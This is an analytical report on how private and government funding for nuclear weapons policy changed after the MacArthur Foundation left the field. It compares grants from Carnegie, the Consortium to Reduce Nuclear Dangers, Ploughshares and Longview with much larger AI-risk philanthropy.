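The index also miscounts grants by subject. For the 2016 edition, the Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group counted the full value of a grant toward every issue it touched, so a $1 million grant on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks would add $1 million to each total. This inflates the nuclear figure, while vague grant descriptions lower it. More than half of the almost 2,000 grants made in 2013 were put in one of the "other" categories, often because the foundation hadn't said clearly what the money was for. One example the compilers give is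 a grant to the International Peace Institute for "general operating support". A nuclear organization's operating grant could easily be classified the same way, so the index may be least accurate for the kind of money that organizations find hardest to replace.

The figures exclude individual donors and governments, which makes MacArthur look more dominant than it was. GiveWell estimated foundation grants at around $30 million a year and noted that NTI had an annual budget of $17 to $18 million, mainly from other sources. Adding NTI's budget to the foundation money would reduce MacArthur's share considerably.

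Some estimates of MacArthur's share of nuclear funding are much higher than Toma's third. Three months after her paper came out, Toma and a colleague, Istra Fuhrmann, wrote in an opinion article, *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022), that MacArthur had supplied nearly 60 percent of the previous year's nuclear money. Sixty percent of the $27.2 million recorded for 2021 is about $16 million, close to MacArthur's usual giving, so the share was high because the recorded total was low, and that total was probably incomplete. In the same passage, they put nuclear issues at less than 1 percent of peace and security funding, but the index has them at 11 percent for 2017, so they may have confused two statistics. A third is the better estimate for foundation money over several years.

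### Three sums for one program

Published figures for MacArthur's nuclear program differ by up to $30 million, mostly because they cover different dates:

- **$100.8 million to 88 organizations.** This is the total in the evaluators' 2020 report, for October 2014 to June 2020. It includes grants that staff had recommended under the older peace and security program, before the board formally adopted the bet. It also includes work the foundation later stopped funding, such as projects on security between India and Pakistan.
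- **$104 million to 87 organizations.** The Arms Control Association gave this figure in July 2021 for grants since 2014. The additional $3 million or so is probably from grants made after the evaluators stopped counting.
- **$130.2 million to 94 organizations.** This is the total in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, written after the program had closed. It matches the MacArthur Foundation's own division of the money into $100 million for the bet and $30 million for the Capstone.

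Adding the Capstone to the $104 million gives $134 million, which is about $4 million too high. Some of the Capstone's early grants are probably counted in both figures, since the MacArthur Foundation has in one place dated the Capstone from 2020.

The Capstone made 52 grants, but the total number of grantees rose by only six or seven. Unless the counts used different rules, nearly all of the final money went to organizations that MacArthur was already funding, even though one of the four pillars was meant to bring in new ones.

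The long-run totals are less reliable. Longley says MacArthur's grants since 1984 also covered conflict resolution and work in Asia and the former Soviet Union, so some of the $460 million that the foundation counts as nuclear security spending before the bet probably had little to do with nuclear weapons. The total for Carnegie Corporation of New York has the same problem. Longley puts its spending on nuclear risk at some $250 million over four decades, across several programs, while Carnegie itself has put its nuclear program at just over $160 million since 1983.

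### What happened to the organizations

MacArthur provided a quarter of the Arms Control Association's budget. The association had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff in 2021, so the grant money paid for about three of them. The association told supporters that it had a good plan for replacing the money and asked them to help.

Tierney wrote to his donors that month "with considerable urgency". In 2024 he told Inside Philanthropy that his center was "very stable in our operations, and we'll adjust accordingly", though he still hoped MacArthur would change its mind. He may have found other money, or the danger may have been smaller than the appeal suggested. Neither statement is ideal evidence, since a nonprofit director has reason to sound worried to donors and calm to reporters. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin* told the same outlet that MacArthur's exit "will prove and is proving disruptive",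 even though her organization had received Capstone money. Emma Belcher, by then at Ploughshares, called it a setback "for the individuals impacted" as well as for the field.

At least one merger was under way in 2022. Toma wrote that Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, would soon merge with Beyond the Bomb, a grassroots group. The merger can't be blamed on MacArthur alone. The foundation included Global Zero among its Capstone grantees that August, and Beyond the Bomb, a barebones group run mainly by volunteers, would have had reasons to merge anyway.

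Not every closure would be a loss. Toma, who had shut down an organization herself, wrote that some funders kept favorite grantees on "philanthropic life-support" for years, with enough money to survive but too little to do much. She thought some groups might reasonably use the moment to merge or wind down. But weak organizations don't always close first, because a group with a rich board member can outlast a better one that doesn't have one.

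In its summary of the Capstone, the MacArthur Foundation wrote that many core organizations were making "progress on securing new funding". That description is generous, because the evaluation found that fewer than half had replaced any of the money. The evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, just as the last projects were ending. Organizations could put off layoffs until then, so their payrolls and tax filings from 2024 onward are a much better test of Toma's brain drain than what their directors said while the grants were still running.

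### Cuts by the US government

Organizations that had turned to government for support faced another loss in 2025, when the Trump administration began cutting federal money for outside research. That year it ended the Minerva program, whose initial funding was about equal to MacArthur's nuclear spending, though Minerva covered national security in general.

Two institutions that Congress created, the United States Institute of Peace and the Wilson Center, also lost most of their staff after presidential orders in February and March 2025 required them to cut back to the legal minimum. The Institute of Peace, which works on preventing conflict, was the tenth-largest grantmaker in the field in an old Peace and Security Funders Group ranking, with $6.7 million in 2008 and 2009. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran a long-standing project on the history of nuclear proliferation. Neither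 was mainly a nuclear organization, so only a small part of their budgets counts as nuclear funding.

These losses shouldn't be added to Toma's $5 million, because they came after MacArthur's last payments and the lost money was mostly for broader work. But they make her forecast look optimistic for any organization that had replaced foundation grants with federal ones. By her figures, the US government was spending $63.4 billion a year on nuclear weapons, about 1,500 times what she expected private funders to give.

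### Is "collapse" the right word?

"Collapse" is probably too strong a word for the change in total funding. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a Founders Pledge report, uses the more accurate phrase "a large reduction". Funding had been erratic for decades, and the $42 million that Toma expected to remain is more than GiveWell's estimate for several major foundations in an earlier period, although GiveWell counted fewer funders. The field has also attracted a new program planning $10 million a year, which doesn't usually happen in a field that has collapsed.

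"Collapse" better describes what happened to the number of large funders. An organization could once apply to both MacArthur and Carnegie Corporation, and if one refused, try the other. After MacArthur left, it had Carnegie Corporation and a newcomer with a short record. The word also fits what happened to the groups in the thin part of Toma's map, which got most of their budget from MacArthur.

This judgment could change once late reports are added to the index totals for 2022 onward. If those totals stay near the $27 million first recorded for 2021, then foundation giving fell by over 40 percent from Toma's average, and "collapse" would be a fair description.

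## Who pays for nuclear work now, and what do they ask for?

Now that MacArthur has left the field, Carnegie Corporation of New York is the largest private funder of nuclear policy work. In June 2026 it renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, partly to emphasize that it is a nonprofit, according to WTOP News' *Carnegie Foundation unveils 2026's 'Great Immigrants, Great Americans' list* (2026). Its earlier grants carry the old name.

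### The funders that remain

Carnegie Corporation of New York gives more for nuclear work than the $8.2 million it announced in January 2026. Three months earlier, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) announced seven other nuclear grants, bringing the total to $11.4 million. Some of that money has to last two years. Even if the foundation had spent it all in one, it would be only about a sixth of the budget of its International Program, which The NonProfit Times' *Tepperman New VP At Carnegie Corporation* puts at more than $70 million a year. Nuclear policy competes for that budget with other subjects. In October 2026, the foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026) offered $500,000 to $1.5 million per grant for peacebuilding and mediation, whereas its nuclear technology call had capped grants at $500,000.

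Longview Philanthropy is the newcomer that Toma expected to give around $10 million a year. Two people manage its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund: Carl Robichaud, formerly of Carnegie Corporation, and Matthew Gentzel, who has worked at OpenAI and for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The fund pays for policy research, unofficial talks between rival powers, and training for people who may go into government. Longview Philanthropy lists two main subjects. One is arms control now that New START has expired. The other is how new military technologies affect deterrence, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection". (Longview also funds work on AI itself.)

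Founders Pledge makes its nuclear grants from a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that also covers AI. Its nuclear grants have concentrated on backchannel talks among the United States, China and Russia. It reports that donors contributed $10.8 million to its catastrophic-risk program in 2025, a total that covers every subject and includes money for the Patient Philanthropy Fund. According to its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), it gave over $1 million from the same fund to projects on advanced AI in those six months.

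PAX sapiens is the grantmaking parent of the Open Nuclear Network, which Persbo directs. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish grantmaker, joined the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in early 2026. In *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), the foundation described its main interest as protecting the international legal order and listed risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to military uses of AI.

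The Ploughshares Fund, now called Ploughshares, is the only one of these funders devoted entirely to nuclear weapons, and it is shrinking. According to its 2025 annual report, *Steadfast in a Fractured World*, its main grants fell from $4.1 million to $2.8 million in the year to June 2025. It spent $7.5 million that year and took in $5.1 million, including investment gains. Its net assets of $21.6 million would cover deficits of that size for about nine years, or fewer if donors' restrictions keep it from spending some of the money.

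That year Ploughshares made 58 grants averaging $54,000, including $300,000 from a separate fund it manages. Recipients included watchdogs near weapons laboratories in New Mexico and California, groups that lobby Congress, a magazine, and a project on the legacy of nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands. None of the 58 one-line grant descriptions concerns AI, space or cyberattacks. Some grants pay for an organization's ordinary work, such as the $125,000 the Arms Control Association received for "continued research", public education and advocacy. That is about the closest available equivalent to MacArthur's former funding of the association, but less than a third of the amount.

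Longview is one of Ploughshares's largest donors and gave it at least $100,000 that year. Adding up the funders' budgets would therefore count some money twice.

### How the Consortium works

Carnegie Corporation of New York organized the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of the initial $10.2 million, over two years (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025).

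Louise Richardson, the foundation's president, said she hoped to attract three groups of donors: people worried about existential threats, funders interested in emerging and disruptive technologies (mainly AI, cyber, space and quantum), and traditional supporters of peace work. The Consortium was therefore looking for money from technology funders before it had invited any proposals, which is probably one reason it presented itself with so much emphasis on AI and space.

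The members don't put their money into a common pot, although Founders Pledge describes them as pooling resources. Carnegie Corporation coordinates, and each funder keeps full control over its reviews and grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. In practice, an application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant submits a short concept note, which all the members read.
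2. The members invite the best applicants to send a full proposal, which outside experts may review.
3. Each member decides whether to support the project, alone or with others.
4. Each member that does so issues its own grant agreement, with its own limit on overhead.

A member can also approach an applicant that the group as a whole has turned down.

Carnegie Corporation supplied $2.99 million of the partnership's $5.44 million first round, or 55 percent. It funded eight of the 12 projects and provided more than half the money for each of the eight. Longview funded ten projects, PAX sapiens five and Founders Pledge one. The Founders Pledge project, Inter Mediate's work on crisis communication between nuclear rivals, received $440,000. Carnegie Corporation paid $400,000 of that, so Founders Pledge apparently contributed $40,000.

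These figures are also relevant to Toma's forecast. The members other than Carnegie Corporation gave a total of about $2.45 million in the first round, so Longview can't have given more than that. If Longview is spending close to $10 million a year on nuclear work, most of that money is going out in other ways.

Founders Pledge argues that most promising nuclear projects need more money than individual funders can provide, and that the Consortium allows larger grants than any of them could make alone. This may be true of the smaller members, but not of Carnegie Corporation. The Consortium's awards averaged $453,000. The 12 grants Carnegie announced on its own at the same time averaged $437,000, and one of them, $800,000 for Princeton, was larger than any Consortium award. Axios had reported at the launch that grants would probably be at least $500,000, but nine of the 12 were smaller.

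A better argument for the Consortium is that one concept note reaches at least five funders, which saves applicants some of the proposal-writing that Benedict complained about in 2004. Applicants who win grants save less work. New America's $650,000 came from Carnegie Corporation, Longview and at least one other funder, so the think tank presumably has at least three agreements to report on. The Consortium seems to have noticed, because in 2026 it promised that members funding the same project would try to reduce the reporting.

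### Two calls for proposals in 2025

Carnegie Corporation of New York asked for proposals on technology before the Consortium existed. Its *Call for Proposals* (2025) on emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks, issued in January 2025, offered up to $500,000 each for projects on how space, AI, cyber and quantum technologies affect nuclear deterrence, crises and arms control. Carnegie preferred organizations that it wasn't already funding. It planned to spend up to $2.5 million on five to seven grants, but it made seven grants worth $3.2 million.

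Organizations that wanted this money had to write about technology. The Arms Control Association, which had lost $400,000 a year in general support from MacArthur, won $500,000 to develop safety recommendations on AI and nuclear operations with the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. If the grant runs for the two years the call allowed, it is worth $250,000 a year before the partners take their share. It therefore replaced only part of the lost funding, with more conditions and on a different subject. The association has always worked to reduce the danger of nuclear use, so its mission has hardly changed, but its staff would probably not have chosen this project if they still had the general support.

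The other six grants were:

- the Federation of American Scientists, with the British American Security Information Council, on whether new technologies endanger mobile missile launchers and submarines ($500,000)
- Princeton University, on which technologies matter most for nuclear stability ($500,000)
- RAND, with the Atlantic Council, on whether new technologies could strengthen deterrence without a large nuclear buildup ($500,000)
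- the Rhode Island School of Design, on how new technologies affect leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis ($500,000)
- the University of Texas at Austin, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, on the damage from nuclear explosions in space ($390,000)
- the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, on preventing conflict in space, with commercial space companies ($320,000)

Funders have long steered applicants this way. In 2016, as the Nuclear Security Summits ended, Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation pledged up to $25 million over two years to secure nuclear materials, according to MacArthur's account when the two announced 11 grants for new ideas on the subject. Robichaud, then at Carnegie, said they had asked how to build on the summits' progress. Applicants for that money had to write about nuclear materials. Funders now offer less. The two foundations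 pledged more than twice as much for that one subject as the whole Consortium committed at its launch for all of nuclear policy.

The Consortium's first call came out in June 2025, as Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) on reducing nuclear dangers. Applicants could request $50,000 to $750,000 over two years, and had to address at least one of five areas:

1. Emerging and disruptive technologies
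2. The future of nonproliferation, arms control and disarmament
3. Open-source information and modeling of nuclear risks
4. Training the next generation of experts
5. Crisis management and control of escalation

The call listed technology first but did not rank its five topics. A group could apply under any of the other four without mentioning AI, although an applicant looking for hints could easily have read the order as a ranking.

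The Consortium was stricter about novelty. Projects could build on current work but had to be "an expansion or evolution" of it, as Carnegie Corporation had also required in January. An organization that only wanted to keep its Iran expert working on Iran had to present this as something new. The rule makes sense for funders who want fresh ideas, and the Consortium's founders were trying to revive the field. But it meant that neither call could properly replace the Preserve grants MacArthur had given the field's core organizations.

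### The odds

The Consortium's first round funded only 2.4 percent of nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy says the round awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in "promising proposals", which is at most 8 percent. Longview doesn't define the term, but the $68 million probably covers only the better applications, since spread over all 500 it would be $136,000 each, less than the smallest award. That total would cover about 150 proposals at the average award size, and at least 91 because no applicant could ask for more than $750,000.

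The funders seem to have turned down 80 or more projects that they thought had promise. Some would have looked worse after a second reading, and funders who are raising money like to show that they have more good projects than they can afford. Still, even if only a third of the $68 million deserved funding, the Consortium would have needed about four times as much as it gave out. These rejected projects are better evidence of a shortage of money than the number of applications, which includes weak ones.

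Applying also takes time. If each concept note took two days to write, the applicants together spent nearly 1,000 working days, about four years of one person's time, before anyone wrote a full proposal.

The process was also slow. The members planned to make final decisions by the end of September 2025, and Carnegie Corporation announced the awards on January 29, 2026. The winners may have heard earlier, but a small group can't easily keep a researcher on the payroll for months while it waits for an almost certain rejection.

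### What won

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists each award's title, amount and funders. The table adds Carnegie's share of each award, from *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026), which Carnegie published the same day.

| Recipient | Project | Type | Award | Carnegie Corporation's part |
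|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Whether new technology could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit | Space | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | International talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | Space | $487,000 | $350,000 |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modeling nuclear escalation in orbit | Space | $275,000 | none |
| Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | Confidence-building measures for US-China competition and emerging technologies | Technology in general | $385,000 | none |
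| Search for Common Ground | Simulating escalation with AI agents | AI as a tool | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Atlantic Council | Wargames on limited nuclear strikes | Other | $680,000 | $385,000 |
| New America | Stopping escalation after a first nuclear use | Other | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modeling the effects of nuclear war | Other | $491,000 | $300,000 |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear potential from public information | Other | $473,500 | $300,000 |
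| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | Other | $440,000 | $400,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Deterring Russia from exploiting a crisis in two regions | Other | $317,500 | none |
| Carnegie Endowment | A shared agenda for China and the West | Other | $190,000 | none |

None of the 12 projects is clearly about AI. Perry World House's project may cover it, since the funders count AI among emerging technologies. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, will use AI to model how conflicts escalate, but its project is about conflict, not AI.

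Three projects about space received $1.36 million, a quarter of the money. Space drew interest because US officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and two of the three projects concern that treaty. The seven remaining awards, worth 60 percent of the money, went to subjects that a nuclear funder might have supported in 1995, such as wargames, crisis hotlines and estimates of China's arsenal.

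This is a rough way of sorting projects. The Wisconsin team might use machine learning in its model, for instance, and an AI expert might take part in the Atlantic Council wargames. But if the funders had mainly wanted work on AI, the term would probably have appeared in at least one project title.

Counting Carnegie Corporation's other grants as well requires some care, because eight of the 20 in its $8.2 million announcement are its share of the Consortium awards in the table. Adding $8.2 million to $5.44 million counts those $2.99 million twice. The correct total for the two January announcements is about $10.7 million, for 24 projects. With the seven technology grants from October 2025, it comes to $13.9 million for 31 projects:

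| Subject | Carnegie Corporation's technology call | Consortium's first round | Carnegie Corporation's other grants, January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 grant, $500,000 | none | 1 grant, $400,000 | 2 grants, $900,000 |
| Space | 2 grants, $710,000 | 3 grants, $1,362,000 | none | 5 grants, $2,072,000 |
| Technology in general | 4 grants, $2,000,000 | 1 grant, $385,000 | none | 5 grants, $2,385,000 |
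| AI as a tool | none | 1 grant, $450,000 | none | 1 grant, $450,000 |
| Other nuclear work | none | 7 grants, $3,242,000 | 11 grants, $4,845,000 | 18 grants, $8,087,000 |
| Total | 7 grants, $3,210,000 | 12 grants, $5,439,000 | 12 grants, $5,245,000 | 31 grants, $13,894,000 |

Projects specifically about space received more than twice as much as projects specifically about AI. The second AI grant is for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training program at the Institute for Security and Technology. The comparison between space and AI is uncertain because five other grants are for technology in general. If all five were mostly about AI, AI would have $3.3 million and space $2.1 million. The Rhode Island project on decisions in a crisis could easily be about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' project on finding missile launchers and submarines would involve sensors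 and satellites at least as much as AI.

On either reading, 58 percent of the money went to nuclear work without an obvious technology angle. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the remaining nuclear funders pushed the field into AI. They pushed it toward several technologies, including AI, and mostly through one funding call.

Access to the rest of the money was unequal, however. Carnegie Corporation gave the 12 grants in the fourth column outside the open calls, and 11 of them paid for ordinary nuclear work. These included $600,000 for Harvard, $500,000 for US Pugwash (a group that brings scientists from rival countries together) and $320,000 for the Scoville fellowship, which trains young specialists. Organizations with an established relationship with Carnegie could continue more or less as before, while others had to compete in an open call, where they either wrote about technology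 or faced odds of about one in forty. Groups that had depended on MacArthur and had few other major funders were the most likely to have to compete this way.

The awards show only which projects the funders chose. To tell whether the calls changed what organizations proposed, we would need the subjects of all the applications. The Consortium said in January that it was releasing data on applicants and their proposals, so it should be possible to check whether AI was more common in rejected applications than in funded ones.

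### The second call

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (April 2026) no longer had a separate area for technology. The Consortium's three areas were now escalation and crisis instability, verification and monitoring, and governance and expertise. AI appears under the first, in a long list that also includes regional proliferation, misperception and crisis communication. An applicant could still propose a project on AI in nuclear command and control, but would have to explain how AI made escalation more likely. The Consortium hasn't said why it made the change. Perhaps the members found that "emerging technologies" attracted vague proposals, or they may have wanted fewer categories.

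As the Consortium relaxed its emphasis on technology, it demanded more evidence of results. Applicants had to name the risk, the people they meant to influence, their existing access to those people and the decisions they expected to change, all within strict word limits. The members said they would not normally give priority to:

- public awareness campaigns with no clear route to nuclear decision-makers
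- meetings without a specified effect on policy or practice
- academic publishing with no plan for getting anyone to use it
- training that doesn't lead to influence over institutions

Each exclusion is defensible, but together they rule out much of what nonproliferation organizations have traditionally done. Track II meetings, for example, often go on for years before they produce anything, and scholars in the late 1980s would have struggled to predict that their work would lead to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program. The two clearest precedents, Hewlett's hundred-odd policy targets and MacArthur's 2030 deadline, aren't encouraging either. But the Consortium asks for a plausible route to lower risk, which is a more modest demand than a global agreement by a certain date.

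The terms improved in some respects. The maximum grant rose from $750,000 to $1 million, and the maximum length from two years to three. A separate tier of $50,000 to $200,000 let individuals and small groups apply without competing directly against RAND. The members also said that a project could receive money without all of them agreeing.

Applications closed on May 29, 2026. The Consortium expected to announce its decisions in late fall or winter and had published no results by early December. The first round used $5.44 million of the original $10.2 million, and about three-quarters of the $4 million Carnegie Corporation had promised. The Global Challenges Foundation is contributing to the second round, and other members may have added money since. Without such additions, about $4.8 million would be left, not quite enough for five grants of the new maximum size.

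## Where does the AI money come from, and how large is it?

In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to reduce the risks of AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the money. The $400 million is more than 70 times what the Consortium awarded in its first round of nuclear grants. Longview's AI program came second with about $60 million, which is still more than the $42 million a year that Toma expected private funders to give for all nuclear work after MacArthur left.

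### Adding up the AI money

These figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to raise or give money, compiled in the summer of 2026. For funders that also support other causes, it counts only their AI work.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | For 2025, published grants from two of its funds |
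| Longview's AI program | $60 million | $350 million | Money from donors it advises as well as its own funds; 2026 projected from the first half |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | An estimate of AI's share of $1 billion planned for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | For 2026, its own stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | For 2026, the middle of a planned $20–40 million |
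| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on AI safety |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | A new fund |
| Total, with four smaller funds | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion | |

The totals are rough. They leave out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, and they count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to a group that makes grants of its own. Longview's figure for 2026 may be too high because it includes the whole rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. If Longview moved over $60 million in 2025 and up to half that in 2024, $89 million leaves almost nothing for earlier years. The website was probably out of date at the end of 2025, so some of the rise may belong to that year.

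On these figures, AI-risk funders gave about 13 times as much in 2025 as Toma expected for nuclear work, and they planned to give over 40 times as much in 2026. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Toma counted only foundation grants, whereas the AI totals include gifts that rich individuals made on an adviser's recommendation. Adding the budget of NTI, which gets most of its money from other sources, would raise the nuclear total to about $60 million. AI funding would then be about nine times as much in 2025 and 30 times as much in 2026.

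A nuclear think tank couldn't compete for all of this money, because much of it pays for technical research, such as testing models or studying how they work internally. The bulletin doesn't separate technical research from policy work, but if policy work got only a fifth of the 2025 total, that would still be $110 million, well over twice Toma's figure for the whole nuclear field.

### What the AI-risk funders buy

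Coefficient Giving made 226 published AI grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. It accepts applications but finds most of its grantees through its own research, which puts organizations without contacts there at a disadvantage. Work on export controls is one route in. In March 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank whose subjects include nuclear command systems, received $240,597 for research and workshops on enforcing export controls on AI chips, according to a grant record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Controlling exports of sensitive equipment has long been part of nonproliferation work, and many people in the nuclear field know how smugglers get around such controls.

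Coefficient has given little money to nuclear work itself. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, a machine-written page, lists $500,000 over two years from Coefficient for Longview's nuclear grantmaking, compared with nearly $16 million in general support for Longview in October 2024. The site makes mistakes, but it links both sums to Coefficient's own grant pages.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000. Tallinn's priorities include certifying data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, off-switches and controls built into hardware. Several of these would need inspection or verification, which arms control experts have worked on for decades. SFF gave IST $400,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology*.

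The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has funded nuclear work more directly than the others. The *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* announced at least $3 million for research on the effects of nuclear war, such as how much smoke burning cities would produce and how it would affect the climate. Grants would typically be $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. The announcement came a few months after MacArthur's staff made their last nuclear grant decisions, but the money was mainly for scientists and would not have paid for lobbying or treaty work. The institute's later grants to organizations in this field were for work on AI, including $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists and $242,981 to IST (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Security and Technology*, 2025).

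Smaller funds are more restrictive. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The new fund will support nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, because its managers see fewer opportunities in other nuclear work and have little expertise in it. It started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be under $150,000, so most would barely pay one senior researcher for a year.

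### Longview's two programs

Longview is the best place to compare AI and nuclear giving because it runs both programs with the same methods. It doesn't publish a total for its nuclear grants, so that figure has to be estimated.

Toma reported a plan to give about $10 million a year. According to Longterm Wiki, Longview had moved over $140 million by late 2025, including $89 million for AI. That leaves about $51 million since 2018 for nuclear risk, biological threats and everything else. A nuclear program of $10 million a year since 2022 would fit within that sum, but a much larger one would not.

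If Longview did give $10 million a year to nuclear work, its AI program was at most about three times that size in 2024 but about 35 times that size by 2026. Nothing suggests that Longview cut its nuclear grants to pay for this growth. The AI program grew because Longview's donors had more money for AI or more interest in it. Longview only recommends most of the grants, and the donors decide whether to make them.

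The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. Longview Philanthropy's *About* lists ten people on AI grants and four on nuclear weapons, so each member of the nuclear team would handle about $2.5 million a year, compared with $35 million for each of their AI colleagues. Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a job advertisement from June 2026, sought one to three more AI staff at base salaries of $120,000 to over $240,000. Strong candidates were expected to know about oversight of advanced AI, audits, controls on computing power and exports, and state legislation, and experience in national security or defense was an advantage.

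According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, the AI program supports technical research and policy work, and the nuclear program targets "the most extreme nuclear risks: wars involving the US, Russia, and China". That priority is defensible for a funder worried about global catastrophe, but it excludes much of what MacArthur funded, such as securing uranium and plutonium or studying Iran's nuclear program.

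Longview's separate funds show the same imbalance. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page reports $20 million raised and $11.1 million granted to 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, an average of about $617,000 each. The fund that let small donors support AI, biological and nuclear work together granted just over $3.5 million in four years. It is now closing, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, because running a public fund takes too much time and Longview is better at advising large donors.

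### Technology founders, AI companies and governments

Foundations set up by technology entrepreneurs mostly fund uses of AI rather than work on reducing its risks. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) announced $73.5 million for 144 organizations. Most of the projects are in areas such as health care, journalism and climate data. The foundation later reported $75.8 million across 149 grants. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is an exception on the 2024 list. The foundation supported its study of how the risks change as companies give outsiders more access to their AI models (*Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative*, 2024).

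Technology founders have also given IST the flexible money that nuclear groups find hard to raise. Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*, a profile compiled from tax filings, records $8.9 million in grants between 2020 and 2024. The foundation of Craig Newmark, who started the website Craigslist, gave $3.7 million of this for general purposes. Hewlett, which had left the nuclear field in 2014, gave nearly $2.8 million, mostly for work on cybersecurity. Only one of the 28 grants, $200,000 from Carnegie Corporation in 2021, mentions nuclear weapons in its purpose. The profile omits SFF's grant and Longview's support, but it shows that IST, which works on nuclear risk, relied mainly on technology money before the AI boom reached its height.

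AI companies and their foundations are newer sources. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, divides its work on AI resilience into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, runs an AI Safety Fund that covers similar subjects. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names projects on detecting biological threats, testing AI agents and overseeing groups of them. Neither list includes nuclear weapons. An organization that took this money to write about AI policy would also have a conflict of interest, much as it would with money from a reactor builder.

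Governments want to buy tests of AI models. The UK and US institutes that do this, and the European Union's AI Office, are small and rely on outside experts, according to Founders Pledge. The EU office was due to gain binding powers over the most advanced models in August 2026. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to prepare tests of AI manipulation for the office before then. These nonprofits needed charitable money first, even though the work was for a regulator. Both are technical organizations, and a nuclear policy group would probably have to hire engineers, or join a partner that has them, to compete.

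None of the five AI grants that Founders Pledge announced for those six months went to a nuclear organization. They totaled about $1.16 million, including donations from Founders Pledge members. By comparison, Founders Pledge's share of the Consortium's first round was apparently $40,000, though it also makes nuclear grants outside the Consortium.

### MacArthur's AI grants

One reported grant suggests that MacArthur went on to pay nuclear organizations for AI work. Longterm Wiki's *MacArthur Foundation* lists $400,000 from MacArthur to IST for reducing the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

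The report that MacArthur made this grant is almost certainly wrong. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's list of 2024 grants includes $400,000 to IST for exactly this purpose, and Grantable also attributes the grant to McGovern, though it lists it twice, which may be a duplicate. MacArthur is not among the 13 donors to IST that Grantable found in tax filings for 2020 to 2024. The wiki page's compiler probably confused the two foundations because their names are similar.

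MacArthur's AI grants have gone elsewhere. The foundation belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that announced $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) dates the launch to October 2025. Ford, which also used to fund nuclear work, is another member. Spread evenly, the money comes to $100 million a year, more than twice Toma's figure for all nuclear giving, but only part of it is open to competition. Each foundation makes "aligned" grants from its own programs, and a smaller pooled fund makes others. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which administers money for other donors, manages the pooled fund.

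The coalition's five subjects are democracy, education, culture, labor and security. The security examples in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, neither of which is typical work for a nuclear group.

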